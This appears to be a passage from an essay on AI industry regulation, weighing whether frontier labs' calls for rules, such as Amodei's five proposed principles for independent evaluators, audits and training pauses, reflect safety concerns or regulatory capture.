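A cartel and a safety agreement can look the same from outside, because in both, rivals agree to hold something back. They differ in what the members do with the time gained and whether anyone can check. Checking is difficult. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and that a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes.

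The evaluators are the most informative part of the plan, because a company with something to hide would not want them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them the full access employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An ordinary business motive has therefore already limited the one step Anthropic promised to take alone.

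David Sacks asked why the companies needed a law when the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to. Amodei answers that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Sacks's question is still awkward for people who say they want a slowdown. In March 2023 Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, and he started xAI the same year. Kayser-Bril writes that none of the executives who signed kept to the pause. Cynics would act this way, but so would frightened people who believed that stopping alone was pointless.

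### The rules the companies ask for

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express recalls the economist George Stigler's well-known argument that industries usually acquire regulation because it benefits them. A large company can easily afford a rule that costs every company $10 million a year, but the same rule would bankrupt a start-up. So the specific rules a company wants are better evidence of its motives than the fact that it asks for regulation.

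On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for an American law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government, or testers it had approved, would audit models, and officials could block the dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
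- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Officials could stop training or release if a model's safety and security did not match its abilities.

Most of these rules would fall on Anthropic itself, and a waiting period would restrain whichever company has the newest model. In a footnote to its February policy, Anthropic asked regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the new rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for stricter state laws and greater exposure to lawsuits.

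But rules for frontier models also protect the companies already building them. A newcomer would have to pay for audits and evaluators as soon as it caught up, without Anthropic's billions. A security standard strict enough to prevent the theft of weights might rule out powerful models with publicly released weights, the free rivals that Andrew Ng accuses the labs of trying to block. Mowshowitz worries that companies could meet the demand for risk assessments with paperwork alone. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

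The essay also seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which would override significant parts of state law. The company may have changed its position, or it may seek different things in public and in negotiation. American lobbying disclosures can't show which, because they record a company's spending and the bills it discussed, but not what it asked for.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News. Once Congress is considering a bill, the amendments each company seeks will be better evidence of what it wants than anything it has published so far.
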